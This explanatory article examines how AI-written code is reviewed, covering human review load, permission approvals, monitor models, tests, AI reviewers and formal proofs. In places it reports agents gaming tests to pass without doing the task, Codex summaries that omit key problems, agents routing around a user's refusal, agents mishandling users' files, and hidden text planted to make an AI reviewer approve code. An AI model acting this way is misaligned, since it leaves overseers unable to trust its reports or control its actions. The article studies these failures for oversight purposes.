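| Check the agent's plan, and assume the code follows it | The plan subtracts the discount before tax, but the code subtracts it afterwards |
| Treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct | None of the tests includes a discount |
| Skim the summary, the function names and the list of changed files | The summary leaves out a change to the rounding rule |
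| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer doesn't know enough Rust to see the mistake |

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They didn't count the faults that slipped through, so we can't tell from the interviews which rules are safe. The last rule is the most worrying, since it leads people to check least when they are least able to recover from a mistake. One developer who hadn't known Go a month earlier released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

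The same people used the shortcuts selectively. Some let agents run freely on prototypes. Another developer read and approved every line of production code, because colleagues who connect their own systems to it would ask exactly how it worked. Reviewing production code more closely than prototypes is sensible, but it becomes harder as the amount of production code grows.

### A company that doubled its output

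In June 2025, the technical chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

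| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

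AI accounts for only part of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a rise of about 46% in a developer's monthly output (0.38 in natural logarithms). Two methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller average gains, of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI use was not randomly assigned, and the company did not limit developers' AI budgets, so other firms may gain less.

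Reviewers have to read all the pull requests, whatever caused the increase. Suppose each developer reviews as many changes as he or she writes, and used to spend 30 minutes on each. That makes 21.2 × 30 = 636 minutes a month. With the same hours and 44.3 changes, the time for each falls to

636 ÷ 44.3 ≈ 14 minutes.

The typical change has also grown from 35 lines to 61, so the reviewer would have to read about 255 lines an hour, up from 70. Or reviewers could keep to half an hour per change and leave 52% of the changes unread. The company found about 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, but the number of pull requests had tripled, so the load on each reviewer still doubled.

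The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that review still worked.

The merge rate shows how often reviewers approved changes, but not whether they should have. A firm whose reviewers approved everything unread would have a high merge rate. Reversals at least depend on what happens after the merge, but they occur only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change. A developer who finds that invoices are one cent out will usually submit a small repair instead.

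At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no records of reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project, which is mildly reassuring. But neither measure covers faults that nobody had found by April, or the cognitive debt a team builds up when it merges code that nobody has read.

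The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read closely and find nothing wrong. But if people had read the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have written more comments, unless the AI reviewers had already caught most of the problems.

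When people do engage with AI-written code, they seem to take longer. AI-marked pull requests at this company drew about 9% more human comments than others of the same size by the same author, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the two studies differ on where the extra effort goes.

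### Approving without looking

Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command or delete a file. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often developers grant it without checking the request. Most of the existing evidence is about why they would.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that the way users approve actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't show what the action would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These counts can't show how often careless approval leads to harm, because nobody reports the times when it did none.

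Users who turn off permission requests may otherwise face hundreds in one session. A *sandbox* can remove most of them by confining the agent to an area where its commands can do only limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut requests in Claude Code by 84%, which would reduce 200 requests to 32. It is unknown whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, and the sandbox protects only what its owner has correctly placed outside it.

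Another option is to have a second model approve actions in the user's place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users may have little or no control over how that model decides. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user prefers, since they may reflect only fatigue and pressure to deliver.

Permissions also can't show whether an agent is doing what the user wants. An agent allowed to edit the billing folder can rewrite the rounding rule while adding customer login, without exceeding its permissions. And if a user refuses an action, the agent will often look for another way to reach the same result, which is useful only if the user objected to the method rather than the result.

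For finished code, GitHub review records are the closest thing to a measurement. In Kraishan's collection, 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's have such records. Some developers may have read Codex's code on their own machines before submitting it, which leaves no record. Codex also had a low rate of reversals, which could mean either that its code was good or that few people examined it.

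### How many defects reviewers find

Researchers could easily measure reviewers' skill by planting defects in agent-written changes and counting how many the reviewers find. Nobody seems to have published such a test with professional reviewers doing their normal work.

The nearest result is from the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, whose participants found 66.9% of the errors planted in a short program they had never seen. They knew the program contained errors and had nothing else to do. A reviewer with 14 minutes, a longer change and no reason to expect a fault will probably do worse. People also raised none of the recorded warnings about passwords exposed in agents' pull requests, which suggests the same.

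*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which an assistant sometimes gave students code with a small deliberate bug, such as a changed operator or number. The 917 students completed 89.57% of their 2,636 sessions successfully. This rate measures how often they ended up with working programs, not how many bugs they noticed by reading.

There is too little data to support strong claims in either direction. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people who review agents' code mostly approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, since real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that independent agents review the code and call in a person only when they are unsure or a change is risky enough. The growth in approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company is consistent with the first claim but doesn't prove it. The proposal depends on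 whether a machine can tell which changes a person needs to see.

### Picking out the decisions that need a person

Developers already try to focus their attention where it helps most, and those in the Reddit discussions put more of it into planning. They tell the agent in advance what it must not do, which files it may change, and what counts as finished. Some turn a review comment they keep repeating into a *hook*, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. The hook runs every time, whereas an agent can overlook a written rule as its working memory fills up.

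None of this reveals a choice that the developer never thought about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second AI system, called a *monitor*, could find such choices and point to the evidence for them. They built three datasets of 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** contains programs whose requirements documents have had several conditions removed, 484 in all. The monitor has to notice what the code does that the document no longer asks for. In the billing program, this might be the rule that old invoices keep the tax rate of their own year.
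- **SilentSwap** leaves the requirements intact and changes the code in five places per program. Every change alters a documented behaviour but still passes the existing tests, as code might that rounds each item on an invoice when the document says to round the total.
- **FeedbackTrace** contains real sessions between people and coding agents, cut off just before the person objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor has to identify that decision from the earlier record.

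Reviewers agreed on the correct answers for 92% to 94% of the items, so people can usually recognise an important decision once someone points it out.

The SpecGAP score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the monitor's findings that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the missing conditions that it finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

For example, if five conditions are missing and a monitor reports four, only two of which are actually missing, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44.

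Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors, first with the ordinary code or session record and then with a graph of it. Their program builds the graph by fixed rules, without AI. It divides the record into pieces of evidence, groups pieces from the same activity and links related groups, so the monitor can read the relevant parts together and trace each to its source.

| Dataset and measure | Average, ordinary record | Average, with the graph | Best model, with the graph |
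|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing conditions identified (F1) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: changed code correctly located | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| FeedbackTrace: sessions with at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The graph usually helped, but in FeedbackTrace even the best monitors identified none of the right evidence in about four sessions out of ten. Monitors also did worse on longer records. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 0.67 for the shortest third of the records to 0.42 for the longest third. The graph raised the 0.42 to about 0.53. People need the most help with long runs, since they can read short ones themselves.

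A monitor can score well on FeedbackTrace by citing a lot of evidence, because one correct piece is enough. A long list of evidence would be of little use to a supervisor with 14 minutes. The sessions include only decisions that users noticed and objected to, so they can't show whether a monitor would find the ones that users overlook.

Sun and colleagues measured whether the monitor was right, but not whether it helped people. Testing that would require showing developers the selected decisions and checking whether they judge the work more accurately, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by verifiability. A list that is right half the time might direct developers to faults they would have missed, but it might also lead them to assume that everything off the list is safe.

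### What agents report about their own work

Most supervisors already get a selection of the agent's work, because the agent ends its run with a summary of what it did. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that agents are wrong about why they did something 10% of the time, and sound just as confident when they are wrong. This is one person's impression from 2025, not a measurement.

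Leaving something out may cause more trouble than stating something false. Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex five research tasks based on problems that had occurred in real projects. In each, Codex working normally did not tell the user about the main problem:

- The plan asked for improvements on two measures without saying which mattered more.
- After a failure, a fallback changed how the program generated random numbers.
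- Some of the data meant for checking a model had got into its training data, so its score appeared to improve.
- The checks of a connection to an outside service passed because the program reused a stored reply and never contacted the service.
- A new method beat an old one after a search with a different budget.

Codex disclosed all five when it had a review step that used the graph. The user then chose between the two measures in the first case, and Codex restored the original random numbers in the second. The researchers picked tasks with known problems, so the five cases show that important omissions happen but not how often.

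A supervisor who relies on an agent's summaries needs to know how often "done" is false and how often a summary leaves out a decision the user would have wanted to check. The figures that AI companies publish about agents at work mostly don't measure this. OpenAI's share of tasks completed without help and Anthropic's session success rate measure whether the work succeeded. An agent that finishes 76% of its tasks could report the rest honestly or claim that they succeeded too.

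A company could measure both the accuracy and the completeness of agents' summaries from records it already keeps. It could take a random sample of finished runs, compare every statement in each summary with the recorded commands and edits, and have experienced developers list the important decisions that the summary omits. Random sampling matters because checking only runs that ended in complaints would exaggerate the problem.

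### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't read the code

Some supervisors can't check an agent's work by reading the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling and payroll, helps with clinical notes, and does background work such as backups and access control. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

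One agent wrote the code after she had approved its approach. A second agent, without access to the first one's conversation, reviewed each change. She then tried the change out on a private copy of the platform. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, without showing any model the others' answers, and weighed their recommendations herself.

She kept control at the points where an agent's work would have lasting effects. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval, and she decided which of the agents' proposed lessons went into the rulebook they read at the start of each session. The agents had no access to the live data, so a bad decision by one couldn't directly expose or destroy patients' records.

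This worked well for things she could see. She could open the scheduling page in the private copy and judge whether it did what she wanted. It worked less well for things that she knew about only through other software:

- Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure.
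- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

A pass rate can look reassuring because it leaves out checks that have silently stopped running. Suppose 12 of 100 checks have stopped and 86 of the remaining 88 pass. The report would show 98%, although only 86% of all the checks have passed.

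She stopped assuming that a test worked because it passed, and had agents recreate specific failures to see whether the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with 84 items from published security guidance that she had not used in writing them, and found that the checks covered 69. That is impressive for someone without training, but a check that covers an item may still miss the problem, as the backup monitors did.

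The case suggests that someone can hold real authority over software without reading it, by controlling what agents can reach and what takes effect. She still had to know what each check had actually measured, and she learned this largely from incidents in which a check's result had misled her. The case doesn't establish that the platform was secure, or that another person could do what she did.

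### How much review would be enough

Whether review at this pace catches enough depends on how many faults a firm can tolerate:

Suppose reviewers with 30 minutes per change catch 60% of the faults and miss 40%. If the number of changes grows 2.09 times and each is as likely to be faulty as before, reviewers can miss at most 0.40 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 19% of the faults without letting more through. They would have to catch 81% in about half the time per change. Otherwise, agents would have to make far fewer mistakes per change than people did, or some other check would have to catch the extra faults.

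Researchers could measure the missing figure by planting defects in agents' changes at several firms. They could model the defects on the changes in *SilentSwap*, which pass the existing tests and leave something for a person to find. They could base the scoring on *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), which tested an AI-run review process on 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. It checked whether the reviewing agent's reasons for rejecting a change named the planted defect. Without the clean changes, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

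The researchers would randomly assign professional reviewers to one of three conditions:

- 30 minutes for every change;
- 14 minutes for every change;
- 30 minutes for each of the changes that a monitor selects, a little under half of them, with the rest accepted unread.

The second and third conditions take about the same number of hours, so comparing them would show whether it is better to read everything quickly or a selection carefully. A planted defect in a change that the monitor didn't select would count as missed. Reviewers would know about the study but not which changes had planted defects. Only about one change in ten should have one, since people who expect a fault in every change look harder than they normally would. The researchers would remove any planted defects that were missed before the code reached users.

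For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 planted defects.

Some reviewers are better than others, so results from the same person are not independent. If each reviewer meets ten defects and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the number of defects needed rises to about 730 per condition, or 73 reviewers. Each would review 100 changes, which would take a little over two months at the rate of He and colleagues' company.

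A similar experiment could measure careless approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes one in which a simulated agent deliberately goes beyond the user's request. The experiment compares human approval of each action, rules that users set in advance, and automated review. It measures how much overreach each method blocks and how much of the user's time it takes.

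If reviewers with 14 minutes caught nearly as many defects as those with 30, firms would have little reason to slow reviewers down, though with doubled output they would still miss about twice as many defects unless agents made fewer. If they caught far fewer and the monitor's selection did better, firms should put their effort into choosing what people read. If neither approach came close to the catch rate a firm needs, the firm would have to merge fewer changes or find checks that don't depend on how fast people read.

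## What tests and AI reviewers can establish

Tests and AI reviewers can check changes about as fast as agents write them. But both miss some faults and sometimes reject good code, so a firm that relies on them instead of human readers needs to know how often each kind of error happens.

### What a passing test suite shows

Suppose the firm takes 10% off orders of €100 or more, and an agent writes this function:

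```
def price(order):
    if order > 100:
        return order * 0.9
    return order
```

The agent's tests check that a €50 order costs €50 and that a €200 order costs €180. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. But the code gives the 10% discount only above €100, when it should start at €100, so an order of exactly €100 costs €100 instead of €90.

A passing test shows that the code gives the expected answer for one input. It does not prove that the code handles other inputs correctly, or that the test's author expected the right answer. Developers often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, but the function here is wrong even though its coverage is 100%.

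If a program passes *n* tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3 ÷ *n* of those inputs. For 200 tests, the limit is 1.5%, or 15,000 failures per million inputs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 69 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of these, 48 passed all 200 random tests but failed an average of 387 times each on a million further inputs.

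### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

If an agent misreads a discount rule, the test it writes for a €100 order will check for the same wrong price that its code produces. Its tests can still catch slips, such as typing 0.09 for 0.9, because the code then differs from what the agent meant to write.

This weakness affects a lot of code because, as Wang and colleagues point out, developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool. StrongDM's team also found that agents sometimes make a test pass without doing the task.

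Having another model write the tests may not solve the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research finding that models' errors vary much less than people's, and that tests written by models focus on the kinds of failure typical of models. The paper treats this as evidence that models can't check one another. But the kinds of error those tests missed were mostly human ones, so the finding is weaker evidence of how well the tests would work on code written by a model.

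### Stronger ways to test

A person can write the tests before the agent starts and prevent the agent from changing them. If she worked only from the firm's rule, her tests would check that an order of €99.99 costs €99.99 and an order of €100 costs €90, and the function above would fail. These tests can't contain the agent's misreading of the rule, although they could contain her own. She also has to think of the inputs that matter.

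*Property-based testing* relies less on thinking of individual inputs. It works like this:

1. The developer states a rule that must hold for every input, such as "an order of at least €100 costs 90% of its listed price".
2. A tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks the rule on each.
3. If an input breaks the rule, the tool looks for a simpler one that also breaks it and reports that.

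Random inputs could easily miss our fault. If orders go up to €1,000 in whole cents, 1,000 random amounts have only about a 1% chance of including exactly €100. The developer should tell the tool to favour amounts near the limit.

Stating rules can also reveal problems in the requirements. A developer might state the rule that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one. The tool would then report that a €99 order costs €99 and a €101 order costs €90.90. The code does what the firm asked, but the firm may want to reconsider its discount.

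*Mutation testing* checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. If every test still passes, the tests did not detect the change.

| Change to the code | €50 test | €200 test | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than 100" becomes "100 or more" | Passes | Passes | No |
| "More than 100" becomes "less than 100" | Fails | Fails | Yes |
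| 0.9 becomes 0.8 | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| 100 becomes 150 | Passes | Passes | No |

The tests catch two of the four changes, a score of 50%. The first change affects only an order of exactly €100, so it points the developer to the missing test. To write that test, she has to look up what such an order should cost, and she discovers that the "planted error" is the correct version. Mutation testing is much less help in finding missing code. If the function should also reject negative amounts but doesn't, changing the existing lines won't reveal the omission.

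When a program replaces an older one, developers can run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference, without working out the right answers in advance. If an agent rewrites the billing program in Rust, the firm could put last year's invoices through both versions, which might expose a forgotten rule about old tax rates. Ron and colleagues found their 387 failures in a similar way, by comparing each program's output with that of a reference program. The method relies on the older program being right, and it can't check features that the older program doesn't have.

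### Tests that accept wrong code and reject right code

Several groups have checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified, so it offers unusually good evidence of how often real tests give wrong results. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that the developers of a Python project fixed. An agent gets the description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The agent's solution must pass the tests that came with the developers' fix, without breaking anything that worked before.

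In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong solutions that pass existing tests. They generated tests for code that those tests did not exercise. They also created plausible but wrong solutions, much as in mutation testing, and added tests to expose them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing solutions from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

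Tests also commonly reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that other correct solutions might not share. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the task description, and 5.1% had other problems.

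The figure of 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because its model had trouble with them. But even if all the other tasks in the benchmark are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated only 5% to 10%.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the answer. On one task, the tests required a setting that the description didn't, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later version of the software. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Engineers identified the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks as tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

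Making tests stronger can also make them too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that the tests they had added to 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating their results, but some remaining tests may still be too strict.

Code can pass a fair test and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for this inconsistency. After the adjustment,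 maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise a change after feedback. The newest agent in the study used a model from September 2025.

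METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%. METR also counted valid changes that failed, while OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid change, so the two results don't conflict.

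### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI review would be most valuable for changes that are wrong but pass the tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a web framework. All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were counted as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*. The other 35 were controls. The reviewers could read the whole project, run it and write their own tests. The researchers varied an effort setting that affects how much work a model does before it answers.

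| Reviewer | Wrong changes stopped, at low / medium / high effort | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% / 53% / 55% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.04 / $0.09 / $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% / 40% / 51% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.02 / $0.03 / $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% / 36% / 49% | 6% / 20% / 11% | $0.002 / $0.004 / $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer approved 45% of the wrong changes. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, then 8.8% of the changes Opus accepts at high effort would be wrong, compared with 16.7% of all incoming changes. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents a change, but it is far from a guarantee that an accepted change is correct. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 changes without any recorded reasoning, including six wrong ones.

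Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that sends every change through an AI reviewer, so the result does not obviously serve their interests. They also raise a serious doubt about their own figures, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem description may not require the behaviour that the change lacked. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions. An AI model made the judgement about those 32 changes, and no person has repeated it.

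In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 defects that people had introduced into real projects and that the projects later fixed. They traced each defect through the project's history to the pull request that introduced it, then gave that pull request to the reviewers. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about 33% of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones.

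Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments could badly overestimate how many defects it catches. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people rather than decide what to merge.

AI reviewers also score modestly on other benchmarks. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) examined reviews that take several rounds of comments and corrections, and the best model scored slightly above 0.55 on F1, which combines precision and recall. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), giving reviewers extra, unorganised files made them worse at finding problems that depended on the surrounding code.

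### Whether models share blind spots

A reviewer that would have made the same mistake as the writer may not recognise it. Engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the answer most of them gave. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers, and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

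Ron and colleagues repeated that experiment with coding agents. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of their 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, however, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

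Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

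These experiments compare programs written by different agents. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares reviewers. Claude produced 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted 150 errors in them. In a new session, Claude found 56 of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were errors that Claude had also found. If their successes had been independent, they would have had only about 24 in common:

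150 × (56 ÷ 150) × (64 ÷ 150) ≈ 24

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), so adding a review by GPT-5.4 helped more than adding a second one by Claude. This was partly because Claude's other reviews happened to find far fewer errors than its first. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. The benefit may therefore come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

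Some errors are hard to find, so any two reviewers would miss the same ones even if they had nothing else in common. Song's experiment also can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted. Song, the study's only author, used a program to match reviewers' comments to the errors and did not check the matches by hand.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used mistakes the models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, without running them, and produced a final version.

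| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own mistakes, so models can find at least some of their own errors. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's mistakes, but it was also better at solving these problems. A different model did no better than Claude at fixing Claude's ten mistakes. These results suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it comes from another company.

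When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 correct solutions and repaired three wrong ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the same tendency to change code that already works. Running the tests again after a review would catch some of this damage. Here, a firm would have done better to let Claude write the code without a reviewer, which gave a success rate of 91.4% for $0.23 per problem, than to have Claude review GPT-5.5's work, which gave 89.7% for $0.44.

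*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. It proposes using several agents based on different models and merging a change only if they all approve it. This would catch more defects, but it would also block more good changes. If three reviewers each independently rejected 6% of correct changes, requiring all three to approve would block about 17% of them. The paper also warns that an attacker could hide text in a change to make an AI reviewer approve it.

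### When an AI reviewer could replace a person

If a person and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of defects, 9% of defects get past both when their misses are independent (0.30 × 0.30), and 30% do when they miss the same ones.

| Out of 100 defects | If misses are independent | If misses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both find | 49 | 70 |
| Only the person finds | 21 | 0 |
| Only the AI finds | 21 | 0 |
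| Both miss | 9 | 30 |

An AI reviewer that misses the same defects as a person is useless as a second reader, but it could replace that person without letting more defects through. If its misses are independent of the person's, it is an excellent second reader, but replacing the person would let through 21 defects that only she would have found. The 21 defects that only the AI finds would make up for those only if they were equally serious.

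To decide whether AI review can replace human review, firms need to know how many defects of each severity people find and the AI misses. *CR-Bench-v2* instead covers only defects that got past whoever accepted the original pull requests, and the best AI reviewers found about a third of them. If an AI reviewer also found a third of the defects missed by a person who misses 30%, then 0.30 × 0.67 ≈ 20% of all defects would remain undetected, about halfway between the two extremes.

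That estimate is rough. Pereira and colleagues used an AI model to remove defects that it classified as impossible to spot in the code, which probably made the rest easier for AI reviewers. We also don't know how carefully people had read the original pull requests. The benchmark leaves out defects that people caught before merging, so it doesn't measure what a firm would lose by dropping human review.

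Researchers could fill in the whole table by having professional developers and AI reviewers judge the same agent-written changes without seeing each other's comments. The changes should come from several models, to show whether an AI reviewer misses more of the defects in code from its own model. Some defects should be ones that agents introduced naturally and that were discovered later, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find. Most changes should have no known defect, so that researchers can also measure false alarms.

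If 42% of the defects are ones that only one of the two finds, as in the independent case, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in their catch rates would take about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.42 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 330 defects.

If human reviewers found hardly any serious defects that the AI missed, and the AI rejected no more good changes than they did, firms could let the AI review in their place. If each found many serious defects that the other missed, firms should use both wherever a fault would be expensive. If many serious defects got past both, adding reviewers of either kind would help little, and firms would need a check that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault or thinking of the right test.

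## Whether a formal proof can replace reading the code

A formal proof doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right test, which is why de Moura and Kleppmann hope people will read specifications and leave the code to a proof checker. This requires agents that can write proofs, and they are improving quickly. It also requires specifications that match what people want, which neither agents nor experts write reliably yet.

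### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an agent might write:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
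    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. A *precondition* ("requires") must be true when the function starts. Here the list *a* must not be empty, because an empty list has no largest number. A *postcondition* ("ensures") is something the function guarantees when it finishes. Here the result *m* must be one of the numbers in the list, and none of them may be larger than *m*.

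A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every pass. The agent often has to supply the invariants, because the verifier can't find them by itself. The last one here states that *m* is at least as large as each of the first *i* numbers. The proof of the second postcondition has three steps:

1. Before the loop starts, *i* is 1 and *m* is the first number, so the invariant is true.
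2. If the invariant is true before a pass, it is true afterwards, because the code replaces *m* whenever the next number is larger.
3. The loop stops when *i* reaches the length of the list. The invariant then covers the whole list, so no number in it is larger than *m*.

With [5, 3, 7], *m* starts at 5, stays at 5 and then becomes 7. The three steps also work for a list of a million numbers. Dafny also proves that the loop ends and that the function never reads past the end of the list.

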